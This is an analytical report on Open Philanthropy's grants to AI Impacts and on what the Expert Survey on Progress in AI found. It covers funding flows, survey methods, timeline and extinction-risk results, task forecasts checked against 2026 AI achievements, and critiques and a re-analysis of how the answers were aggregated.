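# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI Impacts and what its forecasting work delivered

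## AI Impacts and the six grants

AI Impacts is a small research organisation that studies the future of artificial intelligence, especially when machines will be able to do the work people do and how suddenly that will happen. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Grace still leads it. Its two best-known products are the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a recurring survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and an investigation of how often past technologies jumped far ahead of their earlier trend.

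Much of the money for this came from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of them. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to AI Impacts, totaling $1,511,893. The money arrived very unevenly and other donors also contributed, so judging what that sum achieved requires some accounting before assessing the research.

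### Why a funder would want forecasts

Even a foundation that is quite sure AI risk is real has to consider when machines will be able to do most human work, because the date affects what it should fund and when. If such machines are forty years off, it makes sense to fund doctoral students and new academic fields, and to hold back much of the money until people understand the problem better. If they are eight years off, most of that spending would produce results too late, and the money should go to people who can work on existing systems.

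Abruptness also matters because it affects how well people can prepare. If AI improves steadily, weaker systems will probably misbehave first and do tolerable damage, and engineers and governments can learn from the accidents. A sudden jump would remove that chance to learn. It could also leave whoever made the jump far ahead of everyone else, with little time for anyone to react. A funder who expects a jump should therefore pay for safety work before the need is visible, but can wait for better information if it expects steady progress.

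This is the usual argument for such research, but Open Philanthropy wrote nothing so explicit in its grant descriptions. For the first grant, it wrote only that AI Impacts planned to work on "strategic questions related to potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It used the same words in 2018 and 2020. By 2023 it was writing, even more blandly, that AI Impacts "works to answer questions about the future of artificial intelligence". The descriptions contain no milestones or test of success.

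Open Philanthropy seems to have funded AI Impacts partly to use its forecasts. Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the 2020 grant, were Open Philanthropy researchers who wrote their own forecasts of AI timelines, so they were well placed to judge the work and might also use it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funds work on AI risk, lists "philanthropists involved in funding research related to artificial intelligence" among AI Impacts' intended readers in its *2023 Grants*, along with AI researchers and policy-makers. If Open Philanthropy did use the forecasts, part of the benefit would be in its own later decisions, where outsiders can hardly see it.

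### The grants one by one

Five of the six grants, totaling $1,166,893, were for general support, which AI Impacts could spend on any of its work. The sixth, for $345,000, was for the 2023 survey.

| Award date | Sum | Purpose | Route named | Investigator named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | General support | – | – |
| June 2018 | $100,000 over two years | General support | MIRI | Daniel Dewey |
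| November 2020 | $50,000 | General support | MIRI | Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | General support | – | – |
| August 2023 | $345,000 | Expert survey | – | – |
| 2023, probably August or later | $620,000 over two years | General support | – | – |

The 2018 grant renewed what Open Philanthropy calls "our December 2016 support", so the first grant dates from December 2016. The 2018 grant was discretionary, meaning that a programme officer could make it with less internal review than a large grant would need. Open Philanthropy notes that the investigators for the 2018 and 2020 grants reviewed the public descriptions but did not write them, and that AI Impacts reviewed them before publication. The descriptions are therefore unlikely to contain a candid appraisal.

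The November 2020 date comes from Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* (2020), and the June 2022 date from Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022). Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the survey grant to August 2023. Good Ventures adds that the amount changed in March 2024, after the survey's results came out, and gives only the updated figure.

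The largest grant, for $620,000, has the least certain date of the six. Its title gives the year as 2023. Open Philanthropy describes it as following the June 2022 support and doesn't mention the August 2023 survey grant, so it may have decided on the survey grant and this one at about the same time. The $620,000 grant is first on Open Philanthropy's list, which runs from newest to oldest, and this suggests a date of August or later. As of November 2025, the list had no seventh grant.

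Most of the money came late. The first three grants total $182,000, or 12% of the total, and had to last from the end of 2016 to the middle of 2022. That is about $33,000 a year, well short of one researcher's salary in Berkeley. The other 88% arrived within about a year and a half. Although Open Philanthropy funded AI Impacts from 2016, it was a minor contributor to a very small operation until 2022, when its grants became large enough to support several staff.

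### The route through MIRI

AI Impacts has relied on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without legal status of its own. AI Impacts asks supporters to make cheques payable to MIRI and to write "For AI Impacts" on the memo line so that MIRI knows where the money should go. Online gifts to MIRI through the AI Impacts page are labelled this way automatically.

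Open Philanthropy says the 2018 and 2020 grants went through MIRI and names no intermediary for the other four. MIRI may well have handled those too, given that it was still receiving other donors' money for AI Impacts in 2026. A sponsored project's income and spending are recorded in its sponsor's accounts, so an outsider evaluating the grants cannot simply look up what AI Impacts spent in a given year and work out Open Philanthropy's share.

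The grant descriptions give no evidence that this money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports other groups working on existential risk. BERI could not have handled the first grant, because Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates its incorporation to February 2017, two months after that grant. The timeline also lists BERI's own grants up to early 2018, and none of those listed went to AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 in July 2017, but this was for BERI's core staff and its collaboration with an AI research centre at Berkeley.

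BERI is indirectly connected to AI Impacts through a different donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. His donations funded BERI's grants programme, which gave about $2 million in 2019 to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF later became AI Impacts' other large supporter.

### Grants and outputs side by side

Comparing the dates of the funding and the work rules out some plausible accounts of which funding paid for which work. The table includes SFF's awards because any claim about what Open Philanthropy paid for depends on them.

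| Period | Open Philanthropy | SFF | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | $32,000 | – | First ESPAI (2016), with a paper in 2017 |
| 2018–19 | $100,000 | $70,000 | Research on technological jumps |
| 2020–21 | $50,000 | $363,000 | Findings on technological jumps (April 2020) |
| 2022 | $364,893 | $546,000 | Second ESPAI |
| 2023 | $965,000 | $341,000 | Third ESPAI (autumn) |
| 2024–25 | – | – | Results of the third ESPAI (January 2024), a re-analysis (December 2024), a methodology FAQ (October 2025) |

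The first survey is the easiest to credit wrongly to Open Philanthropy's funding. AI Impacts and its academic partners surveyed researchers in mid-2016, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $32,000, that December. The grant therefore cannot have prompted the questionnaire or contributed to its design, though it may have supported the analysis and writing that led to the 2017 paper. AI Impacts names several past supporters, including the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, but does not link any of them to this survey.

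The timing fits better for the study of technological jumps. AI Impacts published the findings in April 2020, near the end of the two years that the $100,000 grant covered. But $50,000 a year would not have paid for much research on its own, and SFF recommended another $70,000 in late 2019. Both were general support, so nobody can say how much of the study each one paid for.

The funding for the 2022 survey is also unclear. Open Philanthropy made its $364,893 grant in June 2022 and the survey ran that summer, so planning must have begun with other money or in expectation of this grant.

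The 2023 survey is the only product that can be clearly traced to a grant. Open Philanthropy awarded money for a survey in August, and AI Impacts conducted one that autumn. AI Impacts had run a survey the year before without a grant earmarked for it, so the $345,000 more plausibly made the 2023 survey larger than made it possible. AI Impacts announced the results on its blog in January 2024, describing the project as a survey of 2,778 AI authors.

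That blog also gives some idea of how the organisation worked during the two-year grant. Besides the survey, AI Impacts published a list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, by Grace and Nathan Young. It also ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes, and Owen Cotton-Barratt announced the winners. Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote the re-analysis of the 2023 survey. General support pays for this range of work, which a count of only the best-known outputs would miss.

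### Who else was paying

From 2019 to 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,671,000 for AI Impacts, all of it for general support and all of it through MIRI. That is more than Open Philanthropy's six grants together. Tallinn accounts for $1,098,000 under his own name. The rest came from the fund's own account, the Future of Life Institute, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and, in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz. (The Future of Life Institute's $162,000 in the 2023 round is probably the same gift that it lists among its own grants for that year, so it should not count twice.)

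By the end of 2021, SFF had recommended $433,000, compared with $182,000 from Open Philanthropy. Over 2022 and 2023, Open Philanthropy was the larger funder, with $1,329,893 to SFF's $887,000, or about 60% of their combined total. Based on these figures, AI Impacts would very likely have survived to 2022 without Open Philanthropy. It is less clear what it could have done after that on SFF's money alone, and the two sources were probably not independent.

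SFF assembles a changing group of assessors, called recommenders, to advise its donors, rather than relying on a programme officer. Each recommender specifies how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and an algorithm has the recommenders take turns allocating money according to those figures. They discuss the results, revise their figures and run the algorithm again (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Under this system, an applicant with money in the bank should look less urgent than one without. In the 2023 round, the organisers settled a parallel programme's grants first to avoid overfunding groups that had applied to both. It would be surprising if recommenders ignored a large Open Philanthropy grant, and to the extent that they took it into account, some of that grant replaced SFF money instead of adding to it.

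The later record is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. SFF awarded AI Impacts nothing in 2024 or 2025, the period the $620,000 was meant to cover, then awarded it $351,000 in 2026. AI Impacts may not have applied in 2024 or 2025, since SFF publishes awards but not applications. AI Impacts also told donors at one point that it was not fully funded through 2023 and could use more money for operating costs, interns, extra researchers and short contracts such as data collection, which counts against the idea of pure replacement.

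The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) repeat awards are also a kind of outside evaluation. Its recommenders, whose membership changes regularly, backed AI Impacts in six rounds between 2019 and 2026. In the 2023 round, each recommender could publicly disown a grant, and none did so for any recipient. But SFF says it designed the process to favour applicants whom at least one recommender is excited to fund. The six awards are therefore stronger evidence that AI Impacts had an enthusiastic recommender each time than that a typical recommender thought highly of it.

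Smaller sums came from other effective altruism funders. The tally in EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* as of July 2022 included $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $250,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November, and AI Impacts leaves the Future Fund out of its own list of supporters, so it is safer not to count the $250,000 as money it could spend.

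Moskovitz, whose fortune was behind Open Philanthropy's six earlier grants, provided $239,000 of the $351,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AI Impacts in 2026. His support therefore continued after Open Philanthropy's grants stopped in 2023, but at a lower level, and with the fund's recommenders making the decisions instead of Open Philanthropy's staff.

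## What the surveys asked and what they found

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has published results for the first three rounds. Most questions stayed the same, so readers can track how opinion changed. The 2023 round, which had its own $345,000 grant, was the largest and is the best documented.

### How a round works

For the 2023 survey, the team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the list had about 21,800 people and that the team found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Because the list includes every author at a venue, nobody at AI Impacts decides who counts as an expert. Each person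 gets a private link, so enthusiasts can't simply pass the survey around.

The team sends a short announcement first, then an invitation some days later. The invitation gives the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk or extinction, because the team doesn't want people's opinions to affect whether they take part. But the 2023 invitation listed some of the researchers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have worked out that these subjects would come up. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace adds that people can look at three pages of questions before they have to answer any, and that extinction first comes up on the third.

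AI Impacts tested the effect of payment before the main mailing by offering $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The main invitations went out on 15 October 2023, four reminders followed, and the survey closed on 24 October. Grace puts the cost of these rewards at around $100,000, equal to nearly a third of the survey grant.

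The survey took respondents about 16 minutes because the software gave each of them only a small part of the questionnaire. Most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Each person saw four of the 39 questions about particular tasks, for example, so each task drew about 250 estimates. The software also randomly assigned different wordings of the same question, which lets the team measure how much the wording affects the answers. This design covers many topics in a short survey, but the well-known figure of 2,778 respondents applies to few individual results. The main forecast of human-level AI is based on 1,714 answers.

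### The definitions and the two kinds of question

The survey has two definitions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the two later rounds, both definitions included instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider the feasibility of automation, not its adoption.

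Respondents give their forecasts in one of two forms, and each person keeps the same form throughout. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out both for HLMI:

- A **fixed-years question** names the years and asks for probabilities. Respondents gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.
- A **fixed-probabilities question** names the probabilities and asks for years. Respondents gave the number of years until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

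Either way, a respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and then averages all the curves. The average curve is the aggregate forecast, and the "50% year" is the year in which it reaches 50%. This is not the typical respondent's own 50% year, and it depends on how the team asks the question and combines the answers.

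### Results of the three published rounds

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave the 2016 figures as 45 years to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 122 years to full automation of labor (FAOL).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NIPS (now NeurIPS), ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Invited | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 (working addresses) |
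| Responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median on direct extinction questions | not asked | 5% and 10% | 5%, 10% and 5% |

The 50% date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew respondents from more venues, but that doesn't explain the shift, because the dates given by respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from the others' by about three months.

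The FAOL dates deserve less weight. They are based on 97 answers in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023, and they rose between the first two surveys before falling in the third. Among people who answered fixed-probabilities questions, the fall from 2022 to 2023 was larger than chance would easily produce. Still, a forecast that can shift by 48 years between rounds gives a planner very little information about the next century. The forecasts also put FAOL about seventy years after HLMI, which is strange because the two definitions describe nearly the same situation.

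Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Among the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

Forecasts varied widely, and some of the variation was related to where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the gap between Asia and everywhere else had shrunk to 11 years. Seniority and citation count made no significant difference to the forecasts in either round.

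Respondents' views on what would follow HLMI changed less. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI. For thirty years after HLMI, the median was 50% in 2016 and 60% in the later rounds. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to about 70% in 2023, with most of the increase before 2022. But respondents in 2023 were split on the pace of progress, with 35% saying that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic and 38% saying faster progress would.

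### The questions about extinction

Each survey asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 2,704 of the 2,778 respondents answered this question. The median probability given to the worst outcome has been 5% in every round. The mean is higher because a minority gave large numbers, but it fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

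"Extremely bad" could cover disasters that fall short of extinction, so in 2022 AI Impacts added more direct questions. Each begins "What probability do you put on" and contains the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the period:

- The first has "future AI advances causing" before that phrase. The median was 5% in both rounds.
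- The second has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" in the same place. The median was 10% in both rounds.
- The third, new in 2023, is the first question with "within the next 100 years" at the end. The median was 5%.

Each respondent saw only one of these questions. The 10% answer is logically awkward, because extinction through loss of control is one way for AI advances to cause extinction and so cannot be the more probable of the two. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that this might be noise, or the well-known tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. Noise was a plausible explanation when about 150 people had answered each question, but it became less plausible in 2023, when 1,321 and 661 people answered and the medians were the same.

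All of these questions also include "disempowerment", so reporting the results as the chance that AI kills everyone is inaccurate. A respondent who expects humanity to survive but lose control of its future should count that outcome too.

### The task forecasts against events

Events can test the survey's task questions sooner than its other questions. A task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, gives waiting times for the six slowest tasks. Of all 39 tasks, respondents expected solving a famous open problem in mathematics to become feasible last, in 27 years (2050).

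The full wording of that task supplies a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and asks for a solution to one of them "without more input from humans". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, on 20 November 2026. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's article that month, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean community, which maintains the software that checked the proof, certified it the next day. On a strict reading, however, the proof does not meet the condition on human input, because Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

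Two other results fit the clause better. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a negative answer to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. In October, OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted solutions or progress on 372, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). That procedure is very close to the one in the survey question, although many of the problems were surely less famous. Together, the three results are strong evidence that the task was feasible by the end of 2026, about 24 years before the 50% date.

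The table lists this task with five others. For two of those five, Grace and colleagues gave only a period in which the 50% date falls.

| Task | 50% year (2023 round) | What AI had done by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance; settled the invariant subspace problem | Very early |
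| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | by 2033 | Scored 100% at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met, on indirect evidence |
| Build a website that handles payments, from a specification | by 2028 | Wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code | Met, on indirect evidence |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and devise the theorems too | 2045 | Solved or advanced 372 problems that people had posed | Open |
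| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 2042 | Led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, under supervision | Open |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Packed car parts in a factory trial | Not yet due |

The Putnam forecast shows how far opinion had already moved. In 2016, respondents expected AI to reach the forecast's standard in this undergraduate maths contest in 33.8 years, or about 2050. The evidence that AI has now reached it is indirect. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reported that two Chinese companies' systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad, which is for school pupils. Systems that can also solve research problems are very unlikely to fail at undergraduate ones.

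The payment website is similar. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) took its figure from Anthropic's securities filing. Engineers still direct and review that work, but building a payment site is a far smaller and more standard job than most of it.

Reasonable judges could disagree about whether AI has done two of the tasks, and the answer depends more on the tasks' wording than on the evidence. The theorem task requires an AI to work "routinely and autonomously" and think up its own theorems, whereas people chose the problems that OpenAI's model attempted. The machine-learning task requires an AI to produce a finished paper from one sentence of instruction, with no further help. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, but Claude worked under human supervision, and leading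 part of a laboratory's work is different from producing a paper alone.

The clearest error in the other direction was about robots. The 2016 respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee within 5.6 years, by about 2022. No robot could do so by then, and the 2023 respondents still placed it in the future. Wiring a house also looks distant. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind (November 2026) announced a humanoid that packed car parts with 96% success, but that is a much more orderly job.

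These cases are weaker evidence about the quality of the forecasts than they might seem. A forecast that gives a task a 50% chance by 2050 can also give it a fair chance by 2026. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and anyone who believes that should give at least the same chance to any single task that HLMI includes. If respondents would have said roughly 10%, the event was a surprise that good forecasters should see one time in ten. A rival who had said 50% would deserve five times as much added credit for it. That is real evidence, but it can't be multiplied by the number of mathematical successes, because the same advance in AI lies behind all of them.

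Checking this soon also biases the results, because a task that arrives early is visible immediately, while a forecast that was too optimistic can't be shown wrong until its date has passed. Scoring the 2023 forecasts in 2026 will therefore mostly reveal forecasts that were too cautious. The 2016 forecasts are better suited to checking, since 20 of their 32 tasks had 50% dates within ten years. A fair test would score all 32, using judges who had agreed beforehand on what each task's wording meant.

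The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks reflects worse on their judgment than any single date. They expected AI to solve the unsolved mathematics problem after house wiring and every other task on the list, but AI solved it while wiring still looked far off. When AI Impacts asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, respondents named computing and mathematical jobs more than any other category. They seem to have misjudged what is hard for a machine in the fields they knew best. Their forecasts were also inconsistent, since their 50% year for HLMI, which requires every task, was three years earlier than their year for the mathematics problem.

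### Publication, and the missing 2024 round

The 2016 results appeared as a preprint in May 2017 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2018. The 2017 paper acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy and others. AI Impacts published the 2022 results on its website that August, within a day of closing the survey. AI Impacts first gave the HLMI date as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data.

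The 2023 results came out as a preprint in January 2024, less than three months after the survey closed. The same journal published the full paper in October 2025. That version reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds together, so both have now passed peer review.

AI Impacts does not seem to have published results from the 2024 round. Grace wrote at the end of October 2025 that they were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by January 2026. Every published forecast in the series is therefore at least three years old and predates most of the progress now worth asking researchers about.

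## How the surveys were used, criticised and re-analysed

### Where the numbers went

The surveys reached an unusually large audience for academic work. In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Grace notes that the 2016 survey was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that when the 2023 results came out in January 2024, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

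Academic authors have often cited the survey without using its numbers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) reviewed 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and listed 11 as giving no figures. Seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI date (2047), and one also gave the FAOL date (2116). The sample is small, but the preference for HLMI is hardly surprising, since the earlier date is more striking.

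Policy researchers use the survey as the standard evidence of what AI researchers expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, gives the survey's HLMI and FAOL dates in the first paragraph of its summary. But it wrongly describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. The survey's definition of FAOL included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The error makes the 69-year gap between the two dates look like a forecast of slow adoption, when it is mostly a result of the survey's wording.

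The surveys' influence is harder to find in Open Philanthropy's own forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimates when developers will have enough computing power to match a reference point such as the human brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 model simulates AI speeding up AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe both models as driven by trends in hardware, spending and algorithms, and don't mention survey answers as an input. Cotra's median was around 2050, about a decade before the 2016 survey's date for HLMI, though the two forecasts were of different things. If the surveys shaped Open Philanthropy's view of timelines, they probably did so as a cross-check on these models.

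### The same question asked two ways

Respondents gave very different forecasts depending on which type of question they received. Adamczewski published the raw 2023 answers, before any curve-fitting or averaging. The medians were:

| Question put to respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
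| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when asked to name years, and within 40 years when asked to name probabilities. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years to 10. Because the software assigned the question type at random, a difference of opinion between the two groups can't explain these gaps.

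For FAOL, the median answer was a 50% chance at 70 years under one question type and a 10% chance at 50 years under the other. These answers concern different probabilities and different years, so they don't directly measure the effect of question type. The two types can be compared directly at the 10% level, where the median was 40 years under the first and 50 years under the second.

The choice between tasks and occupations made a bigger difference. Among people who named years, the median forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away and a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away. The questions also differed in that people forecasting FAOL had first considered several specific occupations, and people forecasting HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither of these differences looks large enough to justify a 50-year gap.

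One EA Forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, concludes from such results that the experts "aren't thinking carefully". That is probably true of many people filling in a 16-minute questionnaire. Grace replies that the team discovered the problem itself, reports it prominently, and keeps every wording in later rounds so that readers can see how large the problem is. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, but the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate.

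The point about averages is weaker than it seems. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but a framing effect pushes a whole group of respondents the same way, so it would remain even in a survey of 20,000 people.

Changes between rounds are more reliable, because a constant bias from the wording should largely cancel out. The 13-year shift in the HLMI date is therefore better evidence than the date itself. Sarma and colleagues similarly rate the general move towards earlier dates as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one.

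### Turning the answers into one curve

Adamczewski's re-analysis, published by AI Impacts in December 2024, tests both the curve-fitting and the averaging behind the published dates. The original team's Gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and it often misrepresents their answers. The team chose the curve that minimised the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. This treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious anywhere on the scale, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of belief than from 50% to 55%.

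In one case, a respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which is about ten percentage points higher but multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When he replaced them with his own curves, which pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed, so the poor fits distorted individual answers but had little effect on the published dates.

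Choosing how to combine the curves is harder. The original team took the ordinary mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski shows that this mean can hardly change even when one forecaster's probability falls sharply. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first forecaster changes to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the mean falls only to 5.05%.

A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 1% is 1/99 and 10% is 1/9. Multiplying these odds and taking the square root gives about 0.0335, which converts to a probability of 3.2%. With 0.1% and 10%, the same procedure gives 1.0%. Extreme forecasts strongly affect the result, which is an advantage only if the forecasters have good reason to be so confident.

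But it doesn't work on the survey data. Many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the whole result zero. Averaging years instead of probabilities fails too, because a few people gave enormous numbers, which pushed the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years. That left Adamczewski with the mean or the median of the probabilities, and he chose the median.

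He also pooled the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions with equal weight, because he considered them two wordings of the same question and expected people to quote a single headline date whatever the authors did. The table compares his curve with his reconstructions of the earlier curves.

| Curve | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
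| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Nearly all of the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from pooling, since the old and new methods give very similar 50% dates for each question taken separately. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, so it would be a mistake to read 2073 as a correction of 2047.

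Using the median mainly changes the ends of the curve. The combined curve reaches 80% earlier than either original curve. Pooling alone could not cause this, because a mixture of two curves lies between them. It happens because the median is not affected by how far a minority is from everyone else. A minority with very low probabilities lowers the mean even by 2500, when most respondents think full automation is nearly certain. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is better as "very low", and says he chose it for a convenient mathematical property.

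Adamczewski is much surer that AI Impacts should show how widely the respondents disagree. On his combined curve, a quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The earlier graphs showed a narrow band around the average. This band measured how precisely the team had estimated the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski acknowledges that some of the spread comes from the different wordings, but the responses wouldn't look like a consensus under any averaging method.

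The re-analysis also produced new public code. The earlier results had depended on files that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts plans to use the new code for future rounds.

### Who answered

Several researchers told Scientific American that the survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation and noted that the list of venues left out the main conferences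 on AI ethics.

The complaint about assuming HLMI applies to only some of the questions. The direct questions about extinction do not assume it, and their medians were no lower. Van Erven's point is harder to answer, because only one of the three direct questions gives a cause, and it is a general one, the inability to control AI systems.

The worry about who took part is more serious, because 85% of the people invited did not answer. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace first replies that about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, and that respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%, so sceptics abandoning the survey midway cannot explain the result.

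Dietterich, by contrast, looked at the questions and answered none. Grace says about 15% of people who look do the same, which comes to roughly 490 people in 2023. If all of them would have answered below 5%, the median of the enlarged group would fall at about the 41st percentile of the existing answers. Grace reports that the 45th percentile was still 5%, so including this group would probably change the median little.

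That leaves about 15,000 people who never looked, and Grace's best evidence about them is indirect. Among respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability they gave for extinction or similar disempowerment was again 5%. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote their views on it. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so committed safety researchers cannot be producing the median.

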